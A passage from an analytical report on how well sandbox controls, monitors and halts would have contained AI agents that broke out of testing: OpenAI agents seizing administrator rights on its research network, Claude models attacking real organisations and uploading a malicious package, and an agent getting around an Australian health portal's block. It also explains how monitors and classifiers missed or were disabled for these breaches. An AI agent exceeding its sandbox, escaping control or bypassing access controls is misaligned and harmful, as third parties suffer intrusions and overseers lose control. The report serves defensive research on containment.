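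A provider-level halt has the same weakness. OpenAI was both the operator and the provider, so it could have cut the agents off from their models. If it had done so on July 8, the attack on Hugging Face would almost certainly not have happened. But the alert that finally made OpenAI act came on July 19, six days after the intrusion ended. A central halt like Control Room, which OpenAI built later, would have helped mainly with the clean-up. OpenAI took until July 23 to shut down the known work using that family of models, and on July 29 it shut down another version it had missed.

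### OpenAI's own research computers

Agents had been trying to get into other parts of OpenAI's network since July 9, and on July 19 they succeeded. One group gained administrator rights on the computer that ran part of Artifactory and moved on to other machines. In a separate test that day, agents running on a different unreleased model found key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage and used it to gain administrator rights again. The agents gained control of a cluster, a group of computers that OpenAI managed together, and reached credentials for its cloud services. They also created connections that may have exposed part of the research network to the internet.

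OpenAI's security software raised an alert the same day. In the first hours of July 20, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They also disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages.

This incident is the best case for a guard outside the host, because the agents had administrator rights. A DPU on every machine, with a short list of permitted addresses, would have made it harder for the agents to move between machines. A guard only at the edge of the network would have missed that movement, because the traffic stayed inside the network.

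Default deny would still have left a gap, because the second group of agents had made credentials that Artifactory accepted as genuine and used them on a service their sandboxes were allowed to contact. Cancelling the keys and wiping the storage after the earlier attacks would have done more against that group than any rule about addresses.

The alert came from unusual requests involving accounts and permissions. This supports controlling agents through their identities, since that approach would place monitoring in the account system. A guard on the path to the model would probably have had evidence too. A halt after the alert would have ended the tests some hours sooner, but it wouldn't have removed the 22 accounts or closed the new connections.

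### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found that Claude models had attacked three real organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). It found a fourth case in August, while gathering transcripts for METR. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

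The agents ran in test environments that an outside company, Irregular, had built. Each had to find a hidden piece of information on a target machine. The instructions stated that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the cause was a misunderstanding between the two companies.

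In each run, one agent worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours. The earliest incident, in January, went unnoticed for about seven months. Nobody stopped any of the runs from outside. An unreleased research model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, couldn't, and then broke into other organisations' systems.

Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, and that seems right. Default deny would probably have helped, because a forgotten rule would then leave the agent with no connection instead of open access to the internet. But if Irregular's staff had believed that Anthropic wanted internet access, they might have written a rule to allow it, and OpenShell and Sentry would both have enforced that rule.

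Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. The results are the best available evidence on what a guard that reads an agent's requests and answers could have done:

- Its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.
- The cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three.
- The classifiers that check autonomous actions in its coding product would have blocked two.
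- A new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event missed the worst one, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

In the case it missed, the monitor concluded from Mythos 5's reasoning that the environment was a simulation. The classifiers did better, but developers switch them off for tests like these. OpenAI says its classifiers would have flagged the agents' ExploitGym work as unsafe. But the assigned work was itself hacking, so a filter that stops all hacking would also have stopped the test. A list of permitted targets avoids this problem because it can allow an attack on the practice machine and block the same attack on anyone else's.

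The ability to halt the runs at the provider level would have made no difference, because nobody at Anthropic knew there was anything to halt. With a live alarm, Anthropic would have had plenty of time to halt the runs, because they were long. A late halt would still have left the malicious package in the repository, and 15 systems installed it.

### The Australian health portal

In June, OpenAI was training a model to answer questions about Australian health data and government spending. The agent requested information from a portal that publishes Medicare statistics, and the portal blocked the request. According to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*, the agent then got around the restriction and opened files that weren't public. CNA's *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government health data portal* (2026) reports that this may be the first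 known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

The damage seems to have been small. OpenAI says the agent obtained aggregate statistics and internal file names, and both sides say there is no evidence that it reached patient records. Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, says the agent also wrote files to an internal server, but OpenAI's published account doesn't confirm this. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reported in September that investigators were still examining the claim.

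Nobody stopped the agent, because neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed the access at the time. OpenAI learned of it in August and notified the agency that runs the portal on September 10, in a message to a general inbox.

A list of permitted addresses would have blocked the agent only if the list had left out the portal, which an agent researching Australian health costs has an obvious reason to use. The portal exists to give data to the public, and anyone can use it without an account. Rules about request methods and paths could in theory have separated the public files from the rest, but OpenAI's staff would have had to know which files the agency considered private.

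A guard that could read the traffic might have done better. The agent kept trying after the portal refused a request, and a classifier could look for that pattern, though it would also flag many harmless agents that retry after an ordinary error. A provider-level halt wouldn't have ended the access sooner, since OpenAI only learned of the access about two months later.

### The answers side by side

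The confidence levels below are judgements based on the published accounts. The first column assumes the rules an operator would probably have written for the task beforehand. The last column assumes staff had only the alerts they actually received and responded as they did.

| Incident | Would default deny have blocked it? | Would a guard on the path to the model have had evidence? | Would a provider-level halt have ended it sooner? |
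|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | No, if only the sandboxes had it (high confidence). Probably, if the package server had a short list too (medium) | Yes (high) | No, because OpenAI acted on an alert only after the break-in was over (high) |
| OpenAI's own computers | Only in part, by slowing the spread between machines (low) | Probably (medium) | Yes, by some hours (medium) |
| Anthropic's four incidents | Yes, unless someone had deliberately allowed internet access (high) | Probably in most cases (medium) | No, because nobody knew (high) |
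| Australian portal | No, if the portal was on the list (medium) | Perhaps (low) | No, because nobody knew (high) |

The middle column is the most favourable, but evidence alone does not stop an agent. OpenAI's staff had evidence in May and June and let the agents continue.

Default deny would have helped most in Anthropic's cases, where the operator wanted no connection but had one by mistake. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos sees both companies' incidents as the kind of containment failure that long-established security practices address. His view fits Anthropic's cases well but the Australian case less well, because a research agent needs some access to outside websites.

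### When the operator's own settings allow the connection

A guard that enforces the operator's settings lets through whatever those settings allow. In the Australian case, the agent had good reason to visit the site, and the trouble was what it did there. AISI's July test was similar. Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real open-source project after the testers had deliberately given it internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

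OpenAI had an earlier case in May, when agents in a training run with approved web access set up a relay on Hugging Face's hosting service and used it to reach other sites. If an operator permits a site that runs visitors' code, agents may be able to reach many more addresses than the policy lists.

Sentry's fixed rules would have allowed the same visits, so only its classifiers could have stopped a break-in, by detecting from the content that a visit to a permitted site had turned into one.

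An operator can reduce the problem by giving the agent stored copies of web pages instead of live ones. When OpenAI's high-risk research agents need web content, OpenAI now limits them to a service of this kind. An agent that reads a saved copy of a government site can't break into the site. But saved copies don't work for a portal that builds each report on request, so some research would still need a live connection.

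The site's owner can also try to keep the agent out. The Australian agency was better placed than OpenAI to do this because it knew which files were private, but its barrier failed and its systems didn't raise an alarm.

### Judging a defence after the attack

The package-server rule looks obvious now because OpenAI has published the route the agents took. In early July, OpenAI's staff closed one route, and the agents found another within two days. So a control that blocked the published route might only have delayed them.

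Monitors benefit from hindsight in the same way. OpenAI says the reasoning monitor it now runs would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it had used lessons from the incident to improve how its monitoring detects this kind of behaviour. Anthropic's results have a similar weakness where it built the monitors after the incidents. A fairer test would use attacks the developers hadn't seen. It is also unclear from OpenAI's claim whether the alert would have come before July 8 or only after the agents were on the internet.

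The published incidents are also a poor sample. Bomey reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of cases in which models had done something problematic. The four here became public because the agents reached other people's systems and somebody eventually found out. They don't include attempts that a sandbox blocked or that nobody has discovered, so the table can't show what share of breakouts a control would stop.

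The accounts of the breakouts may still change. Anthropic first reported that its models had attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. Anthropic later concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief, and that it shouldn't have relied so heavily on what they said they believed. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues didn't cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, so it neither supports nor contradicts Nvidia's claim.

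Hindsight is more reliable for showing that a control wasn't enough, because one known case is sufficient. The July 9 attempt shows that blocking direct internet access doesn't contain an agent that can take over a permitted service, and the June 27 alert shows that detection doesn't help if the people in charge decide to let the run continue.

Rerunning an incident with these controls in place would test Boitano's claim better. Anthropic has built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. Testers could put such a simulation behind OpenShell and Sentry, with a policy written by someone who knew the task but not the route the agents had taken. They could measure how often an agent got out and how long it took anyone to notice. The newer models took harmful actions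 only after stating that they were in a simulation, so the results might not carry over fully to a real network.
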